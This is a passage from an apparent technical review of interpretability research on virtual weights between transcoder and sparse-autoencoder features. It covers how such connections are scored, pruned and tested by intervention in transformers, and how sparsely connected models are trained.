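The total is 331,350,016 weights, more than a hundred times the original 2.9 million parameters. Over four-fifths of them involve attention. Turner and colleagues call the expanded version the virtual weight model. It reproduces the transformer's output exactly, but only because they add the transcoder's error back on every token. They don't score this correction, so their results leave out any computation the transcoder missed.

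None of the six families connects one feature to another, because a one-layer model has only one MLP and so only one set of transcoder features. The study provides direct evidence about how tokens activate features and how features affect the output. It provides evidence about connections between features in deeper models only by analogy, although those connections also pass through a crowded residual stream.

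### Effect on the output and effect on the loss

Effectiveness measures how much the model's output probabilities change when a weight is removed. Turner and colleagues use an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure, here in nats, of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a weight $w$ into the logit of token $j$, the estimate is

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

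where $s$ is the source's activation, $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to token $j$, and the average is over about 537 million tokens of text. The factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ is close to zero when the model has practically ruled the token out.

Suppose a source has activation 1 on 1% of tokens and zero on the rest. It has a weight of 3 to a token whose probability is 0.000001 whenever the source is active. The effectiveness of that weight is ½ × 9 × 0.01 × 0.000001, or 4.5 × 10⁻⁸. The source also has a weight of 1 to a token whose probability is 0.2 whenever the source is active. The effectiveness of this smaller weight is ½ × 1 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 8 × 10⁻⁴, which is nearly 18,000 times as large.

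The average in the formula doesn't contain $w$, so one pass through the text is enough to score all the weights into the logits. For weights into features, Turner and colleagues first work out how much the feature's activation would change, then how much that would change the output.

Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed. For a weight into the logit of token $j$, the change on one token of text is

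$$\Delta \ell = \log\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + sw\,\mathbf{1}_{j\text{ is correct}}$$

If the weight is positive, removing it lowers the score of token $j$ and leaves more probability for the other tokens. The logarithm measures this gain. If $j$ was the right answer, the drop of $sw$ in its score raises the loss.

For the weight of 1 into a token with probability 0.2, the logarithm is −0.135. If the token is correct 20% of the time when the source is active, removing the weight raises the loss on those tokens by an average of 0.2 × 1 − 0.135, or about 0.065 nats. If the token is never correct, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.135 nats. Averaged over all text, both changes are a hundred times smaller, because the source is active on 1% of tokens. The effectiveness is 8 × 10⁻⁴ in both cases, because its formula includes the model's probabilities but not which token is correct.

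### Where harmful weights come from

The two measures are more closely related than they look. Let $q_j$ be how often token $j$ is actually correct in a given context. The helpfulness formula can then be rewritten as

$$\text{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb{E}[\text{KL}] + \mathbb{E}\big[sw\,(q_j - p_j)\big]$$

where KL is the exact divergence that effectiveness estimates. It is never negative, and the other term is zero if the model predicts the token exactly as often as it occurs. An accurate prediction therefore makes any weight with an effect helpful. A positive weight can be harmful only if the model gives the token too much probability when the source is active, and a negative one only if it gives the token too little. In the example, the weight is harmful if the token is correct less than 13.5% of the time.

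Training can leave harmful weights into the logits, meaning weights whose removal would lower the loss, because it can't adjust each weight separately. The 21 million direct weights from inputs to logits all come from multiplying two much smaller matrices through 256 dimensions, so changing one changes many others. The changes that would remove a harmful weight can therefore damage more useful ones. If training could adjust each weight separately until the loss stopped falling, it would move any harmful weight towards zero.

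A harmful weight can also survive because training stopped too early. The model was trained for one pass over about 98 million tokens, and its loss was still falling when training ended. Interference persisted in the fully trained toy networks that Olah and colleagues studied, so early stopping is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Training the same transformer for longer and scoring its weights again would show how many harmful weights disappear.

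### "IN" and the word ACETYLCHOLINE

Turner and colleagues took their first case from an academic paper's title, printed in capitals in the training text. After the token "IN" in ACETYLCHOLINE, a neurotransmitter, the model correctly predicts "E". They split this prediction into contributions from the direct path (the current token and its position), attention, and the MLP. The direct path gives its highest score to " Mrs", attention to "ely", and the MLP to "ATION", which would make the non-existent word ACETYLCHOLINATION. The model predicts "E" because it is the only token that all three score fairly highly.

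The largest direct weight from "IN" is the harmful one to "utions". Both ends are ordinary tokens, so a badly learned feature can't be responsible for this connection. That makes it a cleaner example than the strange connections in earlier studies, which the transcoder or SAE might have caused.

When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "utions" fell far down the list and "E" rose to second place. "T" came first, and it follows "IN" more often than "E" does. The other tokens near the top were also in capitals and made pronounceable words.

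Effectiveness separates the weights much more widely than raw size does. The median raw size is about a third of the largest, so hundreds of weights look roughly as important as the top few. Effectiveness varies by ten orders of magnitude, and its median is about one ten-thousandth of its maximum. The distribution has no gap, however, so researchers still have to choose a cutoff between effective and ineffective weights.

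### Three features

The correction is sometimes unnecessary, as with a feature for Chinese text. Its largest raw weights lead to the East Asian full stop and to byte tokens, which encode parts of Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights suppress Latin-script tokens such as " European" and " fran". The large weights are helpful, so sorting them by effectiveness changes little.

Sorting by effectiveness works less well for feature 3013, the one for French and other European word endings. It moves the Arabic-script tokens down the list, but other harmful weights remain mixed in with the helpful ones. According to the formulas, a positive weight to a token can be both effective and harmful if the model gives that token substantial probability after a French word, but more than it should. No cutoff on effectiveness would separate such a weight from a helpful one with the same score.

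Someone who saw only the raw weights for the feature that fires on line breaks in code might wrongly conclude that it tracks how far into the text a token is. Its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, although its 50 strongest activations are all in repeated blocks of declarations. The weight from the newline token is small, and the strongest negative weights come from other whitespace tokens, even though the feature is weakly active on some of them.

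The position weights barely matter because position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two routes almost cancel. Turner and colleagues measured both routes in 271 contexts and found that each additional unit from the direct route came with about one unit less from attention. Their sum was never more than about 30% of the input needed for the feature to fire.

The feature gets its main signal from attention to tokens that are common in code, such as "public" and ");". This signal is similar at newlines and other whitespace tokens, but the negative weights prevent or weaken the feature's response to whitespace other than newlines. For example, suppose the feature needs a total input of 5 to fire, and attention supplies 6 anywhere in a block of code. The feature fires on a newline, which adds 0.2, but not on a tab, which subtracts 3.

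Ranking by effectiveness put the feature's negative weights near the top of the list, but the researchers still had to trace the inputs from attention to find out what those weights were for.

### Which weights help

To see whether these cases were typical, Turner and colleagues sampled 1,111 weights from all six families and measured how helpful each one was over a billion tokens. They needed that much text because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so the average effect is much smaller than the variation around it. They sampled more heavily from weights with the highest and lowest effectiveness.

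The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss. In the middle of the range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed. At the top, all the sampled weights were helpful, and in every family the most effective helpful weight scored at least ten times as high as any harmful one. Raw size was a much poorer guide to which weights were helpful. Ranking by size produced a smaller gap at the top in some families and none in others.

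Turner and colleagues explain that training strongly pushes the most consequential weights in a useful direction but does little to correct weights that barely affect the output. The rewritten formula for helpfulness supports this for weights into the logits. A highly effective weight can be harmful only if the model's predictions are badly wrong whenever the source is active, and training would probably correct such an error first.

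This is good evidence that some virtual weights are meaningful, in the sense that the model uses them and benefits from them. The researchers measured the effect on the real loss, so no one had to judge whether the connections looked sensible. Some of the helpful weights are still confusing, though, such as the negative weights into the newline feature.

### Removing most of the diagram

If interference accounts for most of the diagram, researchers should be able to delete much of it without damaging the model. Turner and colleagues removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text they had not used for scoring:

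| Share of weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.00015 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |
| 99% | 3.3 million | Large |

A rise of 0.07 nats lowers the typical probability of the right token by about 7%. Removing weights in order of raw size did more damage at every level. This was also true within each family, except for the negative weights from features to logits.

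The method comes from an older technique for shrinking networks. *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla) scored each parameter by half its squared value times the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameter moves from its trained value. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, deleting the parameters with the lowest scores raised the error much less than deleting the smallest parameters. Effectiveness has the same form as this score, but uses the sensitivity of the output probabilities in place of the curvature.

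Le Cun and colleagues also tested whether they could predict the total increase in error by adding up the scores of the deleted parameters. This worked for roughly the first 800 deletions, about 30% of the network. After that, the true error rose faster than predicted, partly because the effect of deleting one parameter increasingly depended on which others had already been deleted.

In *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, Hassibi and Stork found such dependence in every problem they examined. In one example, a network with nine weights had learned to detect whether exactly one of its two inputs was on. Choosing which weight to delete by raw size or by Le Cun and colleagues' score removed one that the network needed, and retraining could not repair the damage. Hassibi and Stork's method accounted for the interactions and adjusted the remaining weights after each deletion. On a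 larger problem based on logical rules, it reduced a network from 58 weights to 14 with no loss of accuracy, and the smaller network was simple enough for researchers to recover the rules.

Turner and colleagues did not adjust the weights they kept. With adjustment, they could probably have removed many more for the same rise in loss, but the result would have been a new model whose connections might not have described the original. Even without adjustment, a pruned diagram differs from the transformer, because no change to the original parameters removes one virtual weight without changing others.

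### Why the researchers still call the model dense

After pruning at 85%, the diagram still has about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original transformer. When Turner and colleagues removed enough weights to match the original's parameter count, the model performed poorly.

They then asked whether a better score could do much better. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, about 13% had no effect, and around 40% were harmful. Even counting only weights whose helpfulness was clearly distinguishable from zero, tens of percent were helpful, or tens of millions of weights in the full model. They concluded that the model is still dense when described using tokens and these features, and suspected that no way of scoring individual weights would do much better.

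The 47.6% figure only weakly supports that conclusion. If training could adjust each weight into the logits separately, nearly every weight with any effect would end up helpful, so a high count doesn't indicate a problem with the diagram. Chance also produces many helpful weights, because a tiny random push on the output has a roughly even chance of being in the right direction. Among the sampled weights that had any effect, about 55% were helpful. Testing on a billion tokens can establish that such a push helps slightly, but not that the weight is part of a circuit.

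Some of the helpful connections may also reflect useful interference. In the networks that Prieto and colleagues trained on lists of words, interference from other words improved the reconstruction of "Christmas" in 81% of the test passages that contained it. Language models could benefit similarly from thousands of small overlaps between related tokens. The resulting connections would lower the loss but be too numerous to read one by one.

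The size of the effects matters more than the number of helpful weights. In the sample, the total effect of the helpful weights is about 13 times that of the harmful ones, and most of it comes from a small share of the helpful weights. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the weights (about 8 million) could account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% (about 45 million) could account for 99%.

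The 2.43% figure rests on fewer than 200 weights in the sample, and losing the other 10% of helpfulness could hurt the model's performance substantially. If the sample is representative, helpfulness across the whole model totals about 6.1 nats, so the lost 10% would be about 0.6 nats. Removing the harmful weights might recover up to 0.5 nats of that. These estimates assume that the effects of single removals add up, which Turner and colleagues expect to be only approximately true. For comparison, the model's total improvement over uniform guessing is 4.94 nats.

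Taken at face value, though, these numbers suggest that another score could do much better than effectiveness. Keeping only the most helpful 2.43% of weights would raise the loss by about 0.1 nats net, while pruning by effectiveness raises it by 0.07 nats with six times as many weights left. The learned ranking that worked well in Arora and colleagues' toy model might do even better, but nobody seems to have tried it on Turner and colleagues' transformer. It would need 331 million scores, far fewer than a modern CLT would require.

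### Whether the units are to blame

Turner and colleagues think the density mostly reflects the units they used. The same computation can need many connections in one set of units and few in another. For example, suppose 1,000 tokens can end a word, 1,000 can begin one, and each token in the first group should slightly promote each in the second. A diagram of individual tokens needs a million connections for this, and removing any of them would lose something. With one extra unit for "a word has just ended", the diagram needs only 2,000.

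The explanation is plausible, and the units have known faults. Turner and colleagues say that several transcoder features respond to unrelated things and that the four attention heads probably do too. But their results don't show that a better set of units exists. Language may contain millions of small associations between particular words, and a one-layer model may do little more than store them.

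Researchers can use the direct weights from tokens to logits to distinguish between these possibilities, because those weights don't depend on any learned features. If they are as dense as the other families, improving the transcoder won't be enough, and researchers will also need to group the tokens. Turner and colleagues suggest grouping them by language or part of speech.

Searches for better units have had mixed results. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) chooses units that are relevant to later computation and interact as little as possible. The method worked on small networks for modular addition and image recognition. In GPT-2 small and a smaller model trained on simple stories, the interactions remained relatively dense and the units were no easier to interpret. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead adds a training penalty on SAE features before an MLP that affect many features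 after it. A similar attempt with CLTs, *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, reports "moderately encouraging" preliminary results. One method's failure doesn't rule out better units, but the claim that they exist needs its own evidence.

A fair test would describe the same transformer in several sets of units and compare how many connections each description needs to reach the same loss. Turner and colleagues propose a similar standard, under which the vast majority of weights in a good set of units should be ineffective or harmful. That standard needs a safeguard, because researchers could make a diagram look sparse by moving computation into the units or into the transcoder's uncorrected error.

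The model's small size also limits how well the results generalize. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that a larger model can learn parts of the data that a smaller one would never learn, even with unlimited training text. A model with only 256 dimensions for its whole vocabulary may therefore have interference that a larger one could avoid. But larger models also store many more features, so it isn't clear whether interference accounts for a larger or smaller share of their connections.

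## Tests by intervention and prediction in larger models

Computing Turner and colleagues' scores would take too much computation in a much larger model. Researchers studying models with many layers have instead used the weights to predict something about a feature, such as which tokens activate it, and then run the model to check the prediction.

### Predicting which tokens activate a feature

WeightLens, the method in *Circuit Insights*, describes a feature with a list of tokens. It collects tokens from strongly connected earlier features and keeps only those that activate the feature when the model processes them on their own. It also takes the inner product of the feature's encoder vector with every token's embedding and picks out tokens with unusually high scores. The cutoff is 4 standard deviations for GPT-2 small and 4.5 for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Finally, it merges different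 forms of the same word.

WeightLens starts at the first layer and works upwards, so each feature can take tokens from finished descriptions in earlier layers. Without the check, wrong tokens would accumulate from layer to layer.

The researchers compared the results with two sets of descriptions that language models had written from text on which the features fire. One set came from Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. The other came from a method that samples each feature's 1,000 strongest activations. They scored about 250 features per layer, partly with a language model as judge. Averaged over ten layers of Gemma 2 2B, the scores were:

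| Score | WeightLens | Neuronpedia | Strongest activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity: does text written from the description activate the feature? | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Responsiveness: does the feature fire more strongly on real text that fits the description? | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Purity: does the feature fire only on text that fits? | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Faithfulness: does changing the feature change the output as the description implies? | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

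WeightLens had the highest clarity in all ten layers, partly because it keeps only tokens that activate the feature, so text containing those tokens will probably activate it too. Its lower purity means that many features also fire on things WeightLens missed. Faithfulness was close to zero for every method. The researchers attribute this to redundancy, since changing a single transcoder feature rarely affects the output much.

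WeightLens also fails to describe many features. It produced at least one valid description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. Many of the others depend on context, so no single token reliably activates them. These context-dependent features are most common in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama. Descriptions written from text were also worse for them, so some may be hard to describe by any method.

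Testing each token on its own can reject good connections. One feature in Gemma's layer 3 fires on Python code that uses the plotting library matplotlib. It has a strong connection from an earlier feature for words such as "plots" and "plotted", but those words don't activate it on their own. WeightLens therefore discards them but keeps "receptor", which activates the feature but has little to do with plotting. A failed test doesn't show that a connection is interference, because the token may need context to activate the feature.

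### A feature for "all"

Another Gemma feature, L20F8684 (number 8684 in layer 20), fires on variants of the word "all". The vocabulary tokens with the strongest direct connections to it are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which mostly appear as the second halves of names. None of them activates the feature, so no one could tell what it does from these weights alone.

Its connections to earlier features are much more informative. One of the strongest comes from L18F8684, a feature two layers earlier whose top tokens include "All", "all" and "ALL". The researchers compared these weights with an attribution graph for the prompt "The team completed all". In the graph, the embedding of "all" contributed 60.67 to the layer-18 feature, far more than anything else. The layer-18 feature contributed 8.03 to the layer-20 feature, which also received 8.91 from the embedding of "all".

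So the model does use the connection between the two features on this prompt. But as with the harmful-request features, the graph is only a partly independent check. It adds to the virtual weight the fact that both features were active. One could test how much the connection matters by switching off the layer-18 feature and seeing whether the layer-20 feature still fires. The layer-20 feature might still fire because it receives so much from the embedding.

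The example shows that raw weights can be misleading for one kind of source and informative for another, even for the same target. *Circuit Insights* does not claim that the connection will appear in every sentence containing "all".

### What changes when a feature is off

WeightLens mainly tests what a feature reads. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, also tested what features write. They studied SAE features from the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and calculated four things from the weights:

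- The encoder vector and the token embeddings show which input tokens excite the feature.
- The decoder vector and the output matrix show which next tokens it promotes.
- The decoder vector and each attention head's query matrix show how it changes what the current token attends to.
- The decoder vector and each head's key matrix show how it changes the attention that later tokens pay to the current one.

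The last two calculations use the attention heads in the next layer.

Liu and Deng counted a feature's set of tokens as coherent if the top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and the scores of the top 100 were concentrated on a few tokens. They set the cutoff for each of these three measures at its median in one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, then used the same cutoffs in every layer. For output tokens, an average of 24.0% of features passed in Gemma 2 2B and 25.6% in Gemma 2 9B.

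That figure of about a quarter depends heavily on the cutoffs. With cutoffs at the 25th percentile, about half of the features passed in both models, compared with about 10% at the 75th. The pattern across layers is more reliable, because it hardly changed with the cutoffs. In the Gemma models, which use the same matrix for input embeddings and output scores, coherent features were common in early and late layers and rarer in the middle. In Llama, which has separate matrices, coherent input tokens were common in early layers and almost disappeared after the first third of the model, while coherent output tokens rose from near zero to over 50% in the last layer. One would expect this pattern if early layers identify words and late layers choose the next one, and random overlap between directions would not obviously produce it.

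Liu and Deng then switched off features that had passed the test and measured the change in the score of each feature's top output token. They did this for up to 100 features in each of eight layers of Gemma 2 9B and eight of Llama. For each one they also switched off a control, a feature that failed all three measures but had a decoder vector of similar length and was active at the same position in the same prompt. Some of the results were:

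| Model and layer | Median change in logit | Median change for control | Pairs with larger change than control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 5 | 1.36 | 0.04 | 92% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 97% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 40 | 7.13 | 0.03 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 1.21 | 0.11 | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 30 | 4.64 | 0.09 | 88% |

Across all 16 layers, the selected feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. This is good evidence that the output weights of coherent features describe something the model does. The evidence is stronger for early layers because more of the model comes after them. After layer 5 of Gemma 2 9B, dozens of later layers could cancel or outweigh the feature's direct contribution, whereas a large effect after layer 40 is less surprising because few layers remain.

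The comparison with controls probably exaggerates the difference. Liu and Deng chose prompts on which the selected feature was most active, but they only required the control to be active at all. They matched the lengths of the decoder vectors, but a feature's contribution to the stream also depends on its activation. They also measured the effect on the selected feature's own top token, which the control had no particular reason to affect. The change in the model's whole output distribution was also much larger for the selected features, which answers the objection about the choice of token but not the one about activation. Because they reported the size of each change but not its direction, these figures don't show that removing a feature made its token less likely.

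This kind of test can't check which tokens turn a feature on, because switching the feature off only removes its output. Liu and Deng acknowledge that their results for input tokens are still predictions from the weights. They checked these results only by asking a language model whether the lists of tokens were coherent. WeightLens does test input tokens, by giving the model a token and observing whether the feature fires.

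### Features that direct attention

The query and key calculations come closer to measuring a connection between two features. If one feature is active on the current token and another on an earlier token, multiplying the first feature's query vector by the second's key vector gives the pair's contribution to a head's attention score. Liu and Deng calculated these scores for all pairs of features in a layer and looked for "query specialists", which would give almost all of their attention to ten or fewer other features, and "key hubs", which would attract a lot of attention from several features.

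More than half of the features in Gemma 2 9B counted as query specialists, compared with about 10% in Llama. In the Gemma models, the number of specialists rose and fell every two layers, matching the models' alternation between attention to nearby tokens and attention to the whole text. Llama, which doesn't alternate this way, showed no such pattern. This suggests the calculation reflects something real about how the models work.

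When Liu and Deng switched off query specialists, attention in the head they had identified changed more than it did for matched controls in 93% to 100% of pairs. For key hubs, the range was 88% to 98%. These tests confirm that a feature affects a particular head. The weights also predict which other features it should attend to, but Liu and Deng did not test that prediction, so attention to the wrong features could have changed just as much.

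### Why direct connections almost always pass

Connections through the residual stream are harder to test than they seem. Suppose a researcher switches off a source feature with activation $a_s$ and measures a target that it feeds directly. With attention and normalization held fixed, the target's pre-activation changes by

$$\Delta f_{\text{pre}} = -a_s V_{st}$$

The target's activation and the virtual weight are both calculated using the target's encoder vector, so the experiment largely repeats the original multiplication.

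This is why Ameisen and colleagues are cautious about their addition experiments. The effect is guaranteed if the intervention extends exactly to the target's layer. An interference weight would also pass the test, because artificially activating a feature changes the target's pre-activation by the predicted amount even if the two never normally fire together. A successful test of a direct connection therefore shows that the arithmetic is right, but not that the model uses the connection on ordinary text.

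Some studies of SAE features avoid this circularity by using a different measure, the similarity between decoder vectors. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky et al., 2025) used it to match features in Gemma 2 2B to likely predecessors in the residual stream one layer earlier and in the outputs of attention and the MLP. Removing the closest match turned off the later feature much more often than removing one chosen at random from the five closest, so decoder similarity helps predict which features influence later ones. However, two nearly identical directions in neighbouring layers may be the same feature carried forward, in which case removing the earlier one also removes what the later one detects.

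In a larger test, decoder similarity missed most of the strong effects. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, studied one layer of Pythia-160M. They used feature activations on text to find pairs of features, one already in the residual stream and one in the MLP's output, that together seemed to produce a third feature after the MLP. They then removed the MLP feature's contribution and measured the effect on the third feature.

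Of 262,735 combinations, 14.5% had a strong effect, meaning that the third feature changed by at least two of its own standard deviations. The share was 70.2% among combinations in which the MLP feature and the third feature had a decoder similarity of at least 0.7, so high similarity was a good sign of a strong effect. But in 88.0% of the combinations with strong effects, neither of the first two features reached a similarity of 0.7 with the third, and in 62.1% neither reached even 0.4. In a more limited check on Gemma 3 4B, 53.6% of strong effects fell below 0.7, so high similarity may miss fewer strong effects in some models.

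These results don't show that virtual weights miss the same connections, because decoder similarity leaves out the third feature's encoder vector. Removing a vector from the stream changes that feature's pre-activation by the inner product of the removed vector and the encoder vector. If Droste and colleagues had used encoder vectors and multiplied by the MLP feature's activation, they could have predicted each change in pre-activation exactly, but that success would have been as uninformative as the ones Ameisen and colleagues warn about.

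### Effects further downstream

A more informative test measures effects beyond the first connection. Suppose an attribution graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a token. Suppressing A will reduce B almost automatically, but the effects on C and the token depend on how the original model responds to the change, so they can contradict the graph.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how well their graphs predict such effects on 20 prompts. They switched off every feature in each graph and recorded how the activations of downstream features changed. They compared these changes with each pair's "influence", a score that adds up all the paths between two features in the graph. The average rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly.

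This is fairly strong agreement, but some of it was to be expected. The pairs included directly connected features, for which the effect is nearly forced and influence probably tends to be high too. A separate correlation for pairs connected only through other features would be more informative. The comparison also ignored the sign of each effect, so it couldn't detect a graph that swapped excitation and inhibition.

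Ameisen and colleagues also compared the effects of the same change in the original model and in a version whose MLPs they had replaced with a CLT. They corrected the replacement so that the two models matched exactly before the change. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4, where zero would be perfect. The differences grew considerably over later layers, as the direction of the effects became gradually less accurate and their size could become badly wrong, especially with the largest CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the size errors arise because the replacement keeps the normalization factors fixed.

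The growing error matters because only the later effects provide a real test. Predictions are most accurate for the earliest effects, where success is nearly automatic. The case studies, including the interventions on addition, gave better results, but their tests were easier to pass. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once, looked only at the direction of the effects, and often chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

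More recent transcoders have similar problems. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compared how six transcoders for Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters and the original MLPs respond to very small changes in their input. On a scale where 1 means the responses point in the same direction, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower in late layers than a sparse selection of the model's own neurons. A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output well on ordinary text and still respond differently when someone intervenes.

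CLTs can also get the sequence of steps wrong. In a small logical circuit with known connections, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that a CLT could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that produced the same behaviour. For example, if feature A activates feature B in the original model, and B activates feature C, the CLT might show A activating B and C separately. The virtual weight from A to C would then be large even though the original model has no direct connection between them. Suppressing B in the original model would reveal the mistake, because C's activation would also fall.

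### From single prompts to global connections

Even a perfect result on 20 prompts would provide little evidence about the global diagram. In the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, about 88 features are active on each token, which form at most 3,828 pairs. If each prompt had 20 tokens, the experiment would cover at most about 1.5 million same-token pairs, out of nearly 50 trillion pairs in the diagram.

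These pairs aren't a random sample either, because attribution graphs leave out inactive features, whose connections are the most likely to be interference. The graphs' predictions may also succeed because of influence through attention, which global virtual weights don't include.

The evidence is therefore stronger for connections to tokens than for connections between features. Tokens exist independently of any transcoder or SAE, so researchers can feed one into the model, or measure its probability, without relying on the features they are testing. WeightLens and the experiments by Liu and Deng show that the weights often predict the results, at least for features associated with particular tokens. For connections between features, the blind case studies and the work on addition show that some strong weights make sense, and the CLT experiments show that graphs predict some effects on particular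 prompts. Neither result measures the share of strong global connections that the model uses.

To estimate that share, researchers could pick pairs of features by virtual weight alone, ignoring whether they fire together. They could then search a large body of text for places where the source is active, switch it off there, and measure the effect on the output and on features that the target feeds. To isolate the connection, they would need to repeat the experiment with the target held at its original value. Any effect that disappeared would have passed through the target. Pairs with smaller weights but equally active sources could serve as controls.

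## Networks trained to have few connections

In all the tests so far, researchers start from a diagram in which nearly every feature connects to every other, and try to pick out the connections that matter. Even after Turner and colleagues deleted the least effective 70% of their one-layer model's virtual weights, 99 million remained. The alternative is to train for sparse connections, which leaves far fewer to sort through. Some researchers train sparsely connected features to describe an unmodified language model, while others train the language model itself with most of its weights at zero.

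### Sparse connections between features

Ordinary SAE training limits how many features are active, but not how many earlier features each one depends on. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik and colleagues added a penalty for that. They trained one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, then calculated how much each output feature would change if each input feature changed slightly. The table of these derivatives is the Jacobian, $J$. Their training loss is

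$$\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE}(x, \hat{x}) + \text{MSE}(y, \hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|$$

where the first two terms measure how badly the SAEs rebuild the MLP's input $x$ and output $y$, $k$ is the number of features active in each SAE, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a typical batch of text, the full Jacobians would have about a trillion entries. But with 32 features active on each side, only 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries per token can be nonzero, so training the pair takes only about twice as long as training one ordinary SAE.

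In a 410-million-parameter model, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large derivatives. The SAEs reconstructed the activations only slightly less well, and their features were about as interpretable as before. Farnik and colleagues also tried the method on a transformer with random weights. The trained model had much sparser Jacobians, and the penalty had a larger effect on it. Heap and colleagues found that interpretability scores often fail to distinguish trained models from random ones, which makes this control valuable. It shows that training produces structure that a sparse diagram can capture, but it doesn't show that any particular connection is meaningful.

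A derivative strictly describes only a tiny change, so Farnik and colleagues tested a larger one by subtracting 1 from input features, whose median activation was 2.5. The output feature changed by almost exactly the predicted amount 97.7% of the time. But the derivative between the same two features can be large on one token and negligible on another, so the method doesn't produce a single diagram for all inputs. It also covers only one MLP at a time.

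Drori wanted a stricter kind of sparsity, in which two features are either connected on every input or never connected. In *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, Drori trained an SAE on each attention layer's output and a CLT for the MLPs of Pythia-70m, a six-layer model. Every virtual weight between their features has a mask, a learned switch with a value of 0 or 1. Each training step runs the features twice:

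1. In the ordinary pass, they read the original model's activations, like any other SAE or CLT features.
2. In the sparse pass, each feature reads only from the earlier features that its masks allow.

If $\tilde{a}_u$ holds the activations of one earlier set of features, the activations of a later set in the sparse pass are

$$\tilde{a}_d = \sigma\Big(\sum_u (M_{ud} \odot V_{ud})\,\tilde{a}_u\Big)$$

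where $V_{ud}$ holds the virtual weights between the two sets, $M_{ud}$ holds the masks, $\odot$ multiplies them entry by entry, and $\sigma$ is the activation function.

The training loss has four parts. Two measure the reconstruction errors of the two passes, one penalises masks that are on, and one is meant to keep the sparse connections faithful to the original model. Drori kept the ordinary pass because errors in the early layers of the sparse pass would otherwise disrupt the training of later layers. Without the ordinary pass, the features might also learn to reproduce the activations by a completely different mechanism.

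This design avoids two weaknesses of TWERA. A mask can preserve a negative connection even if the two features never fire together, and the virtual weights include connections through attention. But the sparse pass still uses attention patterns and normalization factors from the original model. Every feature also receives the token embeddings directly, with no mask, so the sparse diagram omits part of each feature's input.

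Reconstruction improved as Drori allowed more connections, but it was poor throughout. Even with every mask on, the sparse pass did worse than standard SAEs and CLTs because errors built up from layer to layer. Many features never fired, but this also happened in the standard versions, so sparse connections can't be the only cause.

Drori then examined a few features without picking the best ones, in a version where the median feature had about 100 connections. A feature for biographies, especially passages about education, traced back to features for words such as "university" and "faculty". A feature for tokens after a "y" had a strong connection from a feature for tokens after words like "digital" and "visual", which seems unrelated. Another feature, for capitalised words after "of", had 169 incoming connections, mostly from features for "of" in different contexts. The CLTs and SAEs had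 split "of" into many features when one would have been enough.

Drori doubts that these connections are more informative than the largest virtual weights of standard SAEs, but did not compare them, so the examples show that a sparse diagram can contain sensible connections, but not that masking is a good way to choose them. The method would also be hard to scale, because it needs a mask for every pair of features, and a large CLT has trillions of pairs. Drori suggests considering only about 1,000 candidate connections per feature, chosen by how often features fire together. That would save memory but, like TWERA, would miss cases where one feature completely suppresses another.

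### A language model made mostly of zeros

For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the share of nonzero weights over the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

A neuron with only a few connections can read from or write to only a few of the residual stream's dimensions, which Gao and colleagues call channels. This discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons and channels. It also makes most virtual weights exactly zero, while in a dense model almost none are. For example, if one neuron writes to four of 2,048 channels and a later one reads from four picked at random, the chance that they share a channel is less than 1%, and without a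 shared channel the virtual weight between them is zero. The diagram needs no SAE or transcoder, because its units are the model's own neurons and channels.

Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they pruned the model to the smallest circuit that still reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer. They did this by learning which neurons and channels to keep and fixing the rest at their average activation.

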